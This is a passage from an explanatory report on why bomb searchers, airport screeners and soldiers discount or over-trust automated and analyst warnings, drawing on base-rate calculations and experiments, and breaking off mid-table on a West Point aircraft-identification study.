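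It is also unclear whether readers give more weight to the rating of the source or the rating of the content. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal method that starts from the credibility of the content and then adjusts it for the source, in line with findings that intelligence officers weigh content more heavily. Kelly and colleagues found a less consistent pattern among 74 Canadian and British analysts. The analysts thought improbable content from the best source (A5) was less likely to be accurate than confirmed content from an unreliable one (E1), but there was no clear difference with less extreme pairs. When asked which information was more trustworthy, they favoured the better source every time. The analysts rated codes without reports and did not have to make field decisions, such as whether to walk down a track.

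A searcher must still interpret a report with the top grade, A1, because the grade concerns whether a statement is true, not what it implies. For example, the report "Men were digging by the track on Monday" could be graded A1 when the men were repairing a burst water pipe.

### What a bare flag leaves out

The analyst's original report on the farmer's field might describe disturbed soil in a drone image, give the date and exact place, and note that no other source has confirmed it. By the time the report reaches the searcher, it may be only a red square on a map. The searcher then cannot tell whether the disturbed soil on the ground is new evidence or the reason for the square. In the illustrative example, the estimate is 90% if the soil is new evidence and 48% if it is the reason for the square.

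Searchers need to know the basis for a warning just as much when they see nothing suspicious. If the warning rests on disturbed soil and the searcher finds that a fox has been digging there, most of the reason for the warning has gone. If it rests on an informant who heard of a plan to attack the road, the fox's digging doesn't weaken it. A searcher who is given only a red square can't tell which of these conclusions to draw. The searcher also can't tell whether the warning is older than the last search of the track, or whether it began with a bomb technician's misidentification that was later entered in a database.

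British intelligence analysts can pass on more than this by adding a short statement to the confidence rating. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, the statement explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how confidence could be increased. The method is for intelligence assessments, whose readers usually have more time than a crew on a road. But for the field by the track, the statement could fit in two sentences: "Based on one drone image of disturbed soil, taken on Monday. Check whether an animal has been digging."

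## Why do experienced personnel discount automated and third-party warnings?

Most warnings that reach a searcher are false, even when the detector is good. Suppose a convoy has to drive 10 kilometres, the crew in front searches a strip 3 metres wide, and one device lies in that strip. The strip covers 30,000 square metres. The better of Rosen's two radars found nearly all its targets at a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square metre, which would give the crew 30 false alarms. If the probability of detection (PD) is 0.95, the crew also gets 0.95 true alarms on average, so about 3% of its alarms are real (0.95 out of 30.95).

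The table repeats the calculation for a false-alarm rate ten times as high. It also shows the total time the stops would take at ten minutes each, and how much worse a miss must be than a needless stop for stopping to be the better choice under the formula in the first section.

| False alarms per square metre | False alarms on the route | Share of alarms that are real | Time spent stopped | Stopping is worthwhile if a miss is at least |
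|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 3% | about 5 hours | 32 times as bad |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.3% | about 50 hours | 316 times as bad |

A bomb under a truck full of soldiers is far more than 32 times as bad as a ten-minute stop, so a crew should normally stop for an alarm that has only a 3% chance of being real. The same argument may well hold at 0.3%. But few convoys can spend 50 hours on 10 kilometres of road, and frequent halts give attackers more time to strike. The commander of such a convoy needs a quicker way to check alarms, a higher alarm threshold or another road.

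The calculation also assumes that each stretch contains a device. If only one in ten does, the share of alarms that are real falls to 0.3%, even at the lower false-alarm rate. The Husky's false-alarm rate was higher in Afghanistan than in American tests.

Most alarms in minefields are also false. According to Army Times, Jim Harvey of the US Army Research Office and his co-authors estimate that a typical minefield may produce 100 to 1,000 false alarms for every mine detected, which means that about 0.1% to 1% of alarms are real. Ingenia's *Detecting landmines for a safer world* reports that deminers in Cambodia dug up more than 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, and less than 0.3% of them were explosive.

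A very low share of real alarms does not by itself make people ignore them. HALO's teams in Afghanistan met 32,841 metal signals for every mine, by Daniels and colleagues' count, and excavated all of them. HALO requires the digs, each dig shows whether the signal was a mine, and no convoy is waiting for the deminers to finish.

### The "cry wolf" effect

After many false alarms, people tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured this effect in 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they could send the container for rework or let it pass, but they could not inspect it.

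The system raised an alarm for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the proportion of faulty containers across five groups of students, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of alarms were true. Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw the system's record of hits and errors.

By the second half of the experiment, students in the group where 10% of alarms were true answered about 16% of them, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all. Of the 35 students in the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

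Ignoring the alarms made sense in this game. Students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless rework, so they scored best by ignoring any alarm that was less than 50% likely to be true. A crew on a road should stop at a far lower probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a crew would treat alarms that are true 3% of the time, but it does show that people comply more when they know that a larger share of alarms is true.

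A crew may find it hard to judge what share of alarms are real. If each alarm has a 3% chance of being real, about one crew in five will find no bomb in its first 50 alarms. That crew may conclude that its detector is useless, even though it works as well as everyone else's.

The students who responded to only some of their alarms had no way to tell true alarms from false ones. If a crew did the same and stopped at a random one in ten alarms, its PD would fall from 0.95 to 0.095, and each stop would be no more likely to find a bomb. Raising the detector's threshold also reduces the number of stops, but it discards the weakest signals first. Discounting alarms helps only if the searcher can identify those that are likely to be false or has good reason to think the system performs worse than its record suggests.

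In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check an alarm against other data before deciding, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. Checking still helped when it took more effort, but the workload from an additional task affected the benefit. The researchers had predicted that busier people would check less often.

Workload may be a problem for route-clearance crews. *Army Field-Tests 2-Seat Husky Mine-Detection Vehicle In Afghanistan* (Military Periscope, 2010) reports that the driver of a standard one-seat Husky has to steer, monitor the radar and metal detector, and look for command wires. A second crew member could check alarms that a lone driver has no time for, though this is an inference from results with students in a simulated plant. Faster checks would also help. Harvey told Army Times that a sensor his team was developing, which vibrates the metal parts inside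 a mine, might confirm or dismiss a target in about ten seconds. At that speed, checking the 300 alarms in the table would take 50 minutes. The sensor had so far worked only in the laboratory.

People may also stop responding because there are too many alarms, whether true or false. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models people who respond less as alerts become more frequent separately from those who respond less as errors become more frequent. If there were ten devices on the same 10 kilometres, the crew would get about 40 alarms instead of 31, but 24% of them would be real. A crew that had lost faith in the detector should then comply more, while a crew that was short of time might comply less.

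Trained professionals override alarms too. Studies cited in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) found that hospital staff overrode 49 to 96% of drug-safety alerts and that 86 to 99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. The paper notes that staff may override important alerts along with trivial ones, so a high override rate does not show whether they judged the alerts well.

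Some false alarms come from the way an operator handles the instrument. Poor technique with the AN/PSS-14 often produces a radar signal over harmless scrap, according to Schweitzer and colleagues. Refresher training made the out-of-practice operators in Afghanistan more confident and more successful. Soldiers may therefore blame the detector for unreliable results caused by their own technique.

### Reasons besides false alarms

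Searchers may discount a warning for reasons that have little to do with how many false alarms they have seen. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, few of them with people who search for bombs. In *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in UK defence and security, including an Army major who had served in Afghanistan, a helicopter pilot and a head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing, but apparently no bomb technician.

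*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) argues that this kind of gap matters. It questions whether defence organisations should treat the adoption of AI as a matter of rational calculation, as they often do. It favours "naturalistic" research, which studies experts using AI at work, much as Klein studied fire commanders through real decisions. Until researchers study route-clearance crews and bomb technicians this way, any account of why they discount warnings has to rely on evidence from other jobs.

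### Evidence the system lacks

The best reason to discount a warning is that a searcher can see things that a radar or a distant analyst cannot. For example, if the searcher sees something harmless that could have caused the alarm, and such things are ten times as common at false alarms as at real ones, the chance that the alarm is real drops from 3% to 0.3%.

Seeing nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than seeing something suspicious. If half of all devices leave visible ground sign, and 5% of harmless places show something similar, then undisturbed ground lowers the chance of a device only from 3% to 1.6%. A crew that stops for a 3% chance should probably stop for 1.6% as well.

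First-hand accounts partly support the value of local knowledge. Andy Smith, who designs tools and protective equipment for deminers, worked alongside them in six countries and realised how little the people in charge knew about work in the field. But he also found that no two experts agreed on anything, including how to use a metal detector.

Searchers can also talk themselves out of a warning. Standing Well Back's *Why do Bomb techs do stupid things?* discusses the theory that people understand events as stories and tend to make decisions that lead to happy endings. The blogger calls this tendency dangerous for a technician assessing a device, unless the technician recognises it. A tired crew that is running late may prefer to believe that a tin can set off the alarm.

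*Human-Machine Teaming*, an opinion piece from NATO's explosive ordnance disposal centre (EOD COE), argues that operators should keep the final decision so that they can catch rare or worst-case scenarios. This is a good reason to let a searcher stop when the machine has raised no alarm, but a weaker one for letting a searcher drive past an alarm.

### No reasons and no date

A searcher who doesn't know when or why somebody flagged a culvert should ask, if there is time. If there isn't, it is reasonable to discount the flag somewhat because it has no date, but less than one might think. Suppose a fresh flag multiplies the odds of a device by ten and a stale one leaves them unchanged. If half the flags on harmless ground are stale, an undated flag still multiplies the odds by 5.5.

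A lack of explanation matters more for an analyst's flag than for a detector's alarm. A detector with a good test record is just as accurate when it gives no explanation. Few analysts have such a record, so a searcher may have only the analyst's reasons to judge the flag by.

Missing explanations do affect people's trust in automated systems. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that explainability and performance were the most prominent influences on trust in AI among the incidents it examined. Most incidents involved at least two influences, and trust also depended on the people who had built the system or used its results. The pilot whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed lost trust when a system did something unexpected and he couldn't work out why, because he didn't know whether it would happen again.

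The major said he would stop trusting a fellow commander who repeatedly failed to turn up at a rendezvous, but that a machine that failed was "easier to discard". He thought machine failures were harder to understand and predict than human ones. If that is right, a searcher may stop using a detector after errors that he would forgive in an analyst he can telephone. This would be a mistake if the detector were right more often than the analyst, but usually nobody has kept a record of the analyst's accuracy.

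### Somebody else's risk

The analyst who sends a warning stays at headquarters while the crew drives down the road. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, profiled two Husky operators in Afghanistan, Francis Cremone and Joaquin Valera, and mentioned the pressure of working in front of every patrol.

A distant analyst has a motive to warn too often, because they may be blamed if a bomb goes off where they gave no warning, while a needless stop does not affect them. Larsson and colleagues noted that mine-survey staff had a similar motive for calling land suspect. A searcher who knows that an analyst flags every culvert is right to lower their estimate of the chance that any one of them hides a bomb.

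Searchers' own danger should make them more willing to act on a warning. The person in the front vehicle has more to lose from a real bomb than the analyst does, and should therefore stop at a lower probability of one. It would be odd for that person to ignore a warning because its sender is safe.

This explanation of why crews discount warnings is an inference from their incentives. The closest evidence in Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviews is that senior officers were less tolerant of faults in military systems because they had to answer for the consequences.

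### Opponents who change their methods

Rosen describes a contest over IEDs in which tactics and countermeasures constantly change and neither side keeps an advantage for long. A detector that did well last year may therefore do badly now. But this reduces the reliability of its negative results far more than that of its alarms.

Suppose a new kind of device reduces the detector's PD on the 10-kilometre route from 0.95 to 0.5, with the same 30 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real falls from 3% to 1.6%, while the chance of missing the device rises from 5% to 50%. A crew that hears about a new kind of device should therefore look harder where the detector gives no alarm, but has only a modest reason to take its alarms less seriously.

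Karwandyar and colleagues found the same imbalance when they tested image detectors on new photographs. Most of the alarms were correct, but the detectors missed most of the mines.

A searcher's experience also goes out of date. An analyst who has read reports from another province may know about a new method before the crew has met it. If the crew rejects the analyst's warning because it doesn't match anything they have seen, they are relying on experience that predates the method.

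### Equipment that failed to deliver

Security forces have bought bomb detectors that detect nothing. For about a decade from the late 1990s, a network of sellers supplied tens of millions of dollars' worth of fake detectors to countries including Iraq, Thailand and Mexico, according to Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*. Sandboxx's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of the worst cases* reports that the US government's Sandia laboratories tested one of these, the ADE 651, and found it no better than chance.

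Anyone who has carried a fraudulent detector has good reason to ask for test results before trusting another. But once a new detector has done well in a blind test on similar ground, the earlier fraud is no longer a reason to discount its alarms.

The fraud also shows that users can trust a device too much. James McCormick, who led the marketing of the ADE 651, received a ten-year prison sentence in 2013, according to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*. The Intercept's *This fake bomb detector is blamed for hundreds of deaths* (2015) reported that fake detectors were still in use two years later, so some users were evidently still not suspicious enough.

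Genuine equipment can also disappoint its users. In 2005, users of the first production version of MINEHOUND needed a laptop and a cable to set up its radar several times a day. Daniels and colleagues, two of whom worked for its makers, call this too cumbersome for routine use. The next version, a year later, needed neither the laptop nor the cable. A deminer who rightly gave up on the first version would still have been wrong to reject the second without seeing it.

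A clearance manager with more than 20 years' experience of metal detectors wrote in a foreword for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that manufacturers rarely understand exactly what people need in the field. Smith puts some of the blame on the buyers, saying that the people who manage demining are rarely open to new ideas and want equipment that looks familiar, however inappropriate. Smith designs new tools and so has an interest in the matter, but if he is right, some of the resistance is not caused by bad experience of earlier equipment.

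### Professional identity

People who are proud of a hard-won skill may resent a machine that does part of the job. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviewees, an analyst who studies how people work with autonomous systems, said that aircrew want to fly the planes themselves rather than have systems do it. This is second-hand evidence about pilots, and applying it to bomb technicians is a guess. Psychologists have also studied algorithm aversion, where people reject advice because it came from a machine, in experiments on other tasks.

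Pride never justifies discounting a warning, because it has no bearing on whether a device lies under the road. But it can be hard to distinguish from the desire to keep skills sharp, which several interviewees felt because they expected to have to take over when a system failed. That is a good reason to practise without the machine, but not to ignore an alarm while the machine is working.

Professional pride does not always lead personnel to discount machine warnings. Staff Sergeant Geer, the Husky operator whom Higgins profiled, enjoyed being at the front of the convoy and using the vehicle's radar to find bombs, as the Army had trained him to do, and he became very good at it. He saw reading the radar as part of his craft and an alarm as a chance to use his skill.

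## What have tests with airport screeners shown about automated explosives warnings?

Tests with airport screeners can measure how trained searchers treat a warning about a bomb, while interviews and simulated chemical plants can only suggest why searchers discount warnings. Researchers can recruit professional screeners, show them realistic X-ray images, decide how often the machine is wrong, and score every answer because they know what is in every bag. None of this is easy to arrange on a road. Cazares, in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, groups air cargo scanners with counter-IED equipment because both can do well in testing and then give so many false alarms in use that operators ignore them or turn them off.

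Most of the experiments come from a connected group of Swiss researchers, including David Huegli (spelled Hügli in some papers) and Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich. Their studies share methods and image libraries, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies by separate teams.

### How a screener resolves an alarm

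An explosives detection system for cabin baggage analyses the X-ray image of a bag and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. The screener usually sees the bag from two angles and, at many airports, has 15 seconds to decide about it. Two-angle systems detect 75 to 90% of explosives and give false alarms on 6 to 20% of bags, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025).

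Airports handle the frame in one of two ways. With on-screen resolution, the screener judges whether the frame marks a real threat, then clears the bag or sends it to secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. With an automated decision, every bag with a frame goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks. Most countries use the automated decision, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), but some use on-screen resolution so that staff have fewer bags to search.

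Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Airports insert stored images of weapons and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, and inspectors run covert tests. Together these raise the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4%, and the share with explosives to 1 to 2%.

### Three systems with different error rates

For *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners with simulated detection systems. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and "bare" explosives. Bare explosives are explosive material without the other parts of a bomb, and they are harder to recognise. The table gives the results as CASRA reports them. The third system simulates an airport that switches its detector on for only a quarter of bags.

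| Simulated system | PD of the machine alone | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found 79 to 88% of the complete bombs with every system, including the one that marked only 21% of explosives by itself, so they evidently recognised most of these bombs without help. But with the first system, they dismissed about half the true alarms on bare explosives, and people and machine together found far fewer of these than the machine would have found alone. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect.

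The share of alarms that screeners acted on was close to the share that were real, but they did not always act on the right ones. A perfect screener would act on exactly the 30% of alarms that are true. These screeners did better than chance, acting on true alarms more often than on false ones. They also dismissed most of the first system's many false alarms, so they sent about the same share of harmless bags to secondary search with all three systems. But for bare explosives, they could not reliably tell by eye which alarms to dismiss.

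Alarms at a real checkpoint are less likely to be true than those in the experiment. The figures in the table fit a test in which about 9% of images contained explosives. If the share were 1 to 2%, as at an airport with inserted images and covert tests, only 4 to 8% of the first system's alarms and 11 to 20% of the second's would be true. Screeners might then dismiss even more true alarms, though the experiment did not test shares this low.

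### Harder images

Some airports let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the X-ray images harder to read. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) compared easy images, of bags with the electronics taken out, with hard images, of bags with the electronics left in. They tested 100 screeners at one airport and analysed the results of 98, about half of whom had less than a year's experience.

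Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb and 32 a gun or knife, always inside an electronic device. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detection system, a second saw them in separate trays with the system, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the system. The system marked 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and gave 34 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms marked a bomb.

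| How often screeners reported a threat | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, alarm | 58% | 46% |
| No threat, alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Bomb, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| No threat, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

The screeners found more bombs in trays when they used the system. But by these figures, with it they found only about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, while the system alone marked 75%.

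When the system gave no alarm, screeners missed 60% of the bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the absence of an alarm, especially with hard images. However, screeners looking at bags reported fewer threats than those looking at trays in every row of the table, with or without an alarm. They may have been unable to see the bombs, and may have become less willing to call anything a threat. The experiment's measure of reliance doesn't distinguish screeners who trust the absence of an alarm from those who see nothing suspicious. A group that searched packed bags without the system would have helped to separate these explanations. There was no such group, so the experiment also can't show how much the system helped with packed bags.

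The screeners also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Their answers did not correlate significantly with how often they acted on its alarms or accepted the absence of an alarm.

### Searching every bag with an alarm

If screeners dismiss about half the true alarms, an airport could search every bag that sets off an alarm instead of letting screeners decide which of them to search. The table gives a rough estimate of what this would achieve, based on the 2022 results. It assumes that a secondary search always finds the bomb and that screeners treat images without an alarm as they did in the experiment.

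| Images | Bags sent to secondary search | Bombs found | Harmless bags or trays searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays | Those the screener finds suspicious | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays | These and every one with an alarm | 85% | 18% |
| Devices in bags | Those the screener finds suspicious | 39% | 4% |
| Devices in bags | These and every one with an alarm | 80% | 13% |

For packed bags, the rule would double the share of bombs found and more than triple the number of harmless bags that staff have to search. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared how screeners at two international airports performed with on-screen resolution, an automated decision and no detection system. The automated decision led to the best detection. It also led to slightly more false alarms, but the researchers thought an airport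 could accept them.

Whether an airport can search every bag with an alarm depends on its scanners. CASRA cites computer simulations in which existing staff could test all such bags if about 5% of bags had an alarm, but it calls searching 20% of bags impractical. The system in the 2022 experiment raised an alarm on about 10% of harmless images, so the case for searching every bag with an alarm is strongest for newer scanners with fewer false alarms. This rule does not help detect a bomb that the machine misses, so Huegli and colleagues want screeners to keep inspecting every image.

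### A frame in the wrong place

A false alarm on a bag that contains something else dangerous is called a miscue. For example, the frame may surround a harmless object while a knife lies at the other end of the bag. In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners to see whether such frames draw attention away from the real threat. They excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete results, leaving 99 for analysis.

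The screeners judged 534 images, including 64 with a bomb, 32 with a gun and 32 with a knife. For every group, the system marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms, a probability of detection of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, but the location of the false alarms differed. One group saw them all on harmless bags. Another saw only miscues, which were false alarms on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. A third group saw half of each kind.

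Bomb detection rates hardly differed, at 93%, 92% and 90%. Since the system marked only 75% of the bombs, the screeners must have found at least 60% of those it missed. They did much better than the screeners in the 2022 experiment, whose system also marked 75% of the bombs, probably because the bombs in this experiment were easier to recognise.

Both groups that saw miscues detected fewer knives than the group that saw none, a difference of about eight percentage points. Guns are easier to see, and the group whose false alarms were all miscues found about as many of them as the group that saw no miscues. Screeners in the all-miscue group also acted on fewer of the false alarms. Average trust was about 3 on a seven-point scale in all three groups.

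The third group saw half as many miscues as the second but did no better at finding knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign of a weapon elsewhere, because every wrong alarm they saw came with one. Screeners at an airport could not rely on that clue, so the third group's results are probably a better guide to how they would perform at work.

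CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends clearly instructing screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. But the researchers had told all the screeners before the test that an alarm could be false while a gun or knife lay elsewhere, and those who saw such alarms still missed more knives. A firmer instruction might work better, though the experiment did not test one. Opening every bag that triggers an alarm would give staff a second chance to find a missed knife.

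### Experts and novices

Experienced searchers might need a machine less than beginners do, or might be better at judging when to trust it. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never done the job, and later excluded one student for poor performance. Half the images contained a knife or a gun, and none contained explosives. Half the people in each group worked without help. The others could switch at any time between no support, a frame around the whole bag, and a frame around the suspicious object. The aid gave false alarms and miscues but never missed a target.

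The researchers measured detection with d′ ("d-prime"), which combines hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A person with no bias toward yes or no would be right about 72% of the time with a d′ of 1.15, and about 88% with a d′ of 2.3.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
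|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Targets correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The aid clearly helped the students but did little or nothing for the certified screeners. With only 15 people in each group, the difference between the students' and screeners' gains in d′ fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference in their gains at locating targets was significant. Students with the aid still performed far worse than screeners without it.

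The certified screeners were more confident in their ability than the students, rating it 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4. Screeners and students trusted the aid about equally (4.3 and 4.0 out of 7) and chose about the same level of support. Yet the screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms, compared with 58% for the students. When the aid gave no alarm, the screeners agreed 96% of the time and the students 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to agree more often, and suggest that experts use the aid to confirm a judgement they have already made.

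This does not show that experts are more willing to follow a machine. Certified screeners found many more of the targets, and a screener who finds the gun unaided will agree with a correct alarm without having followed it. The researchers also left out three certified screeners who never turned the aid on and who may have been the most sceptical. None of the experts had more than three years' experience, and they worked with grey images although they were used to colour.

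Hättenschwiler and colleagues found a similar pattern with explosives. Experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without a detection system, and the system improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year on the job found more of both with the system. The two groups came from different airports and were not equally familiar with such aids, so experience may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, both studies suggest that a machine helps most with the threats a searcher is worst at finding, which for an expert may be a small and unfamiliar part of the job.

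### Newer scanners and learning software

Airports are replacing two-angle X-ray machines with computed-tomography scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can turn. CASRA (2025) describes a controlled study of hold baggage in which screeners found more bombs with these images than with flat ones. The study's title in CASRA's publication list says the images were of equal quality, so screeners probably did better because they could turn the image. The new scanners may give false alarms on fewer than 5% of bags, but Huegli and colleagues based that forecast on what airports and manufacturers told them.

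Other software is now designed to detect guns and knives as well as explosives. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced an eye-tracking study of where screeners look with and without such software, but had no results yet. Canada's national screening authority, CATSA, has been collecting data at Toronto's main airport since December 2025 to measure such a system's detection and false-alarm rates, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026).

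In trials away from passengers, CATSA is also testing a mode in which officers see only the images that trigger an alarm. It expects this to focus their attention on the riskiest bags. However, nobody would then look for the bombs that the machine missed. If a machine finds 75% of bombs and screeners would have found 60% of the rest, as in the 2025 miscue experiment, the new mode would lower the PD by 15 percentage points. With a machine that finds 95%, the loss would be three points.

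Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, also found that people add less as the machine improves. Students used a simple danger-or-safe alarm while searching simulated subway baggage for weapons and sharp tools. Their d′ was about 70% higher than the machine's when the machine was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. Each group had six students, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the machine, which makes the human–machine combination look better than it was.

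### From the checkpoint to the road

Professionals dismiss many true alarms when they cannot check them by eye, and this is the finding most likely to apply in the field. A Husky driver who gets an alarm over undisturbed ground is in much the same position as a screener who sees a red frame around a harmless-looking shape. But only about 3% of the driver's alarms would be real in the example of a 10-kilometre road with one device, whereas between a quarter and 60% of the alarms in the screening experiments marked an explosive. The exact rates at which screeners complied therefore cannot be used to predict how often a road crew would comply.

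Airports can search every bag that triggers an alarm because the second check is quick and fairly safe. The screener hands the bag to a colleague a few steps away, and the queue hardly slows if alarms are rare. A road crew has to stop the convoy and probe the ground, perhaps while being watched. Mine clearance is closer to the airport in this respect, since HALO's deminers already investigate every metal signal.

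Screeners also have a steadier job. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening, and the experiments followed the same pattern in quiet rooms. Even so, CASRA's *Publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* (2024) reports that detection declined with time on the task, especially when the workload was high. A driver who has watched a radar screen for hours while steering may well miss more.

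The screening system's error rates were also steadier than a radar's. Huegli and colleagues told screeners the system's hit and false-alarm rates before the tests, and those rates stayed the same throughout. A radar's rates change with the soil, so a crew has to keep reassessing how far to trust it.

Few field searchers can keep up their skills as screeners do. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that European rules require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months. They also cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, in which detection improved steeply over roughly the first 50 hours of computer training and more slowly after that. A crew that is out of practice, as the Army's PSS-14 operators in Afghanistan were, would probably be worse than certified screeners at telling true alarms from false ones and at finding devices the machine had missed.

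## Do soldiers trust machine advice too little or too much?

Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical writers on military AI often assume soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Three recent experiments with military personnel found much less deference. Yet Iraqi police relied for years on a bomb detector that did not work, and in 2003 American air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had mistaken for missiles.

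Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. It can be a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice, or an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A searcher who drives over freshly disturbed soil because the radar gave no alarm makes an omission error. Omission errors are a form of excessive reliance on the machine, while commission errors are a form of excessive compliance with it.

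Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is at least as accurate as the alternative. A soldier who ignores a poor detector, or who would have ignored the same warning from a colleague, is not showing algorithm aversion. Researchers can detect it only by comparing how people respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person.

### Approving a strike

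*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, compares how soldiers respond to information from a machine and from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to build a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested its effect in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

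The researchers also gave some participants more detail about the basis for a recommendation, and Shereshevsky reports that this eliminated the difference. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the detail consisted of three pieces of source data. The abstract, which Schneier quotes, reports only a reduction in aversion. Neither account gives the size of the original difference, so the preference for human sources may have been slight or strong.

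The study is good evidence that these participants did not defer to the machine more than to people. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong to prefer people, because willingness to approve a strike does not measure accuracy. Their preference was sensible if they thought, with good reason, that human officers made fewer mistakes. Participants could also have deferred too much to both, which comparing the two would not reveal. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

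Accounts from the war in Gaza suggest that soldiers can trust machine advice too much. Israeli intelligence officers said that they spent only seconds checking people whom a system called Lavender had listed as suspected militants, according to Fortune (2024). The list reportedly reached 37,000 names, and the officers said that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The Israeli military says that trained people make the targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

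The officers' accounts and the experiment could both be right. A study participant considers a few scenarios and knows that researchers are watching, while an officer with thousands of names, most of low importance, may not have time to question the machine's advice. A quick approval also doesn't prove that the officer trusts the machine. Commanders may have decided in advance that its error rate was acceptable, which is how *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) interprets the reports about Lavender.

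### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a task with right and wrong answers, in which they judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. The two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

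Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most test rounds, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst after their first answer, and could then keep or change that answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the features they had learned, but in some of the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden.

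| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

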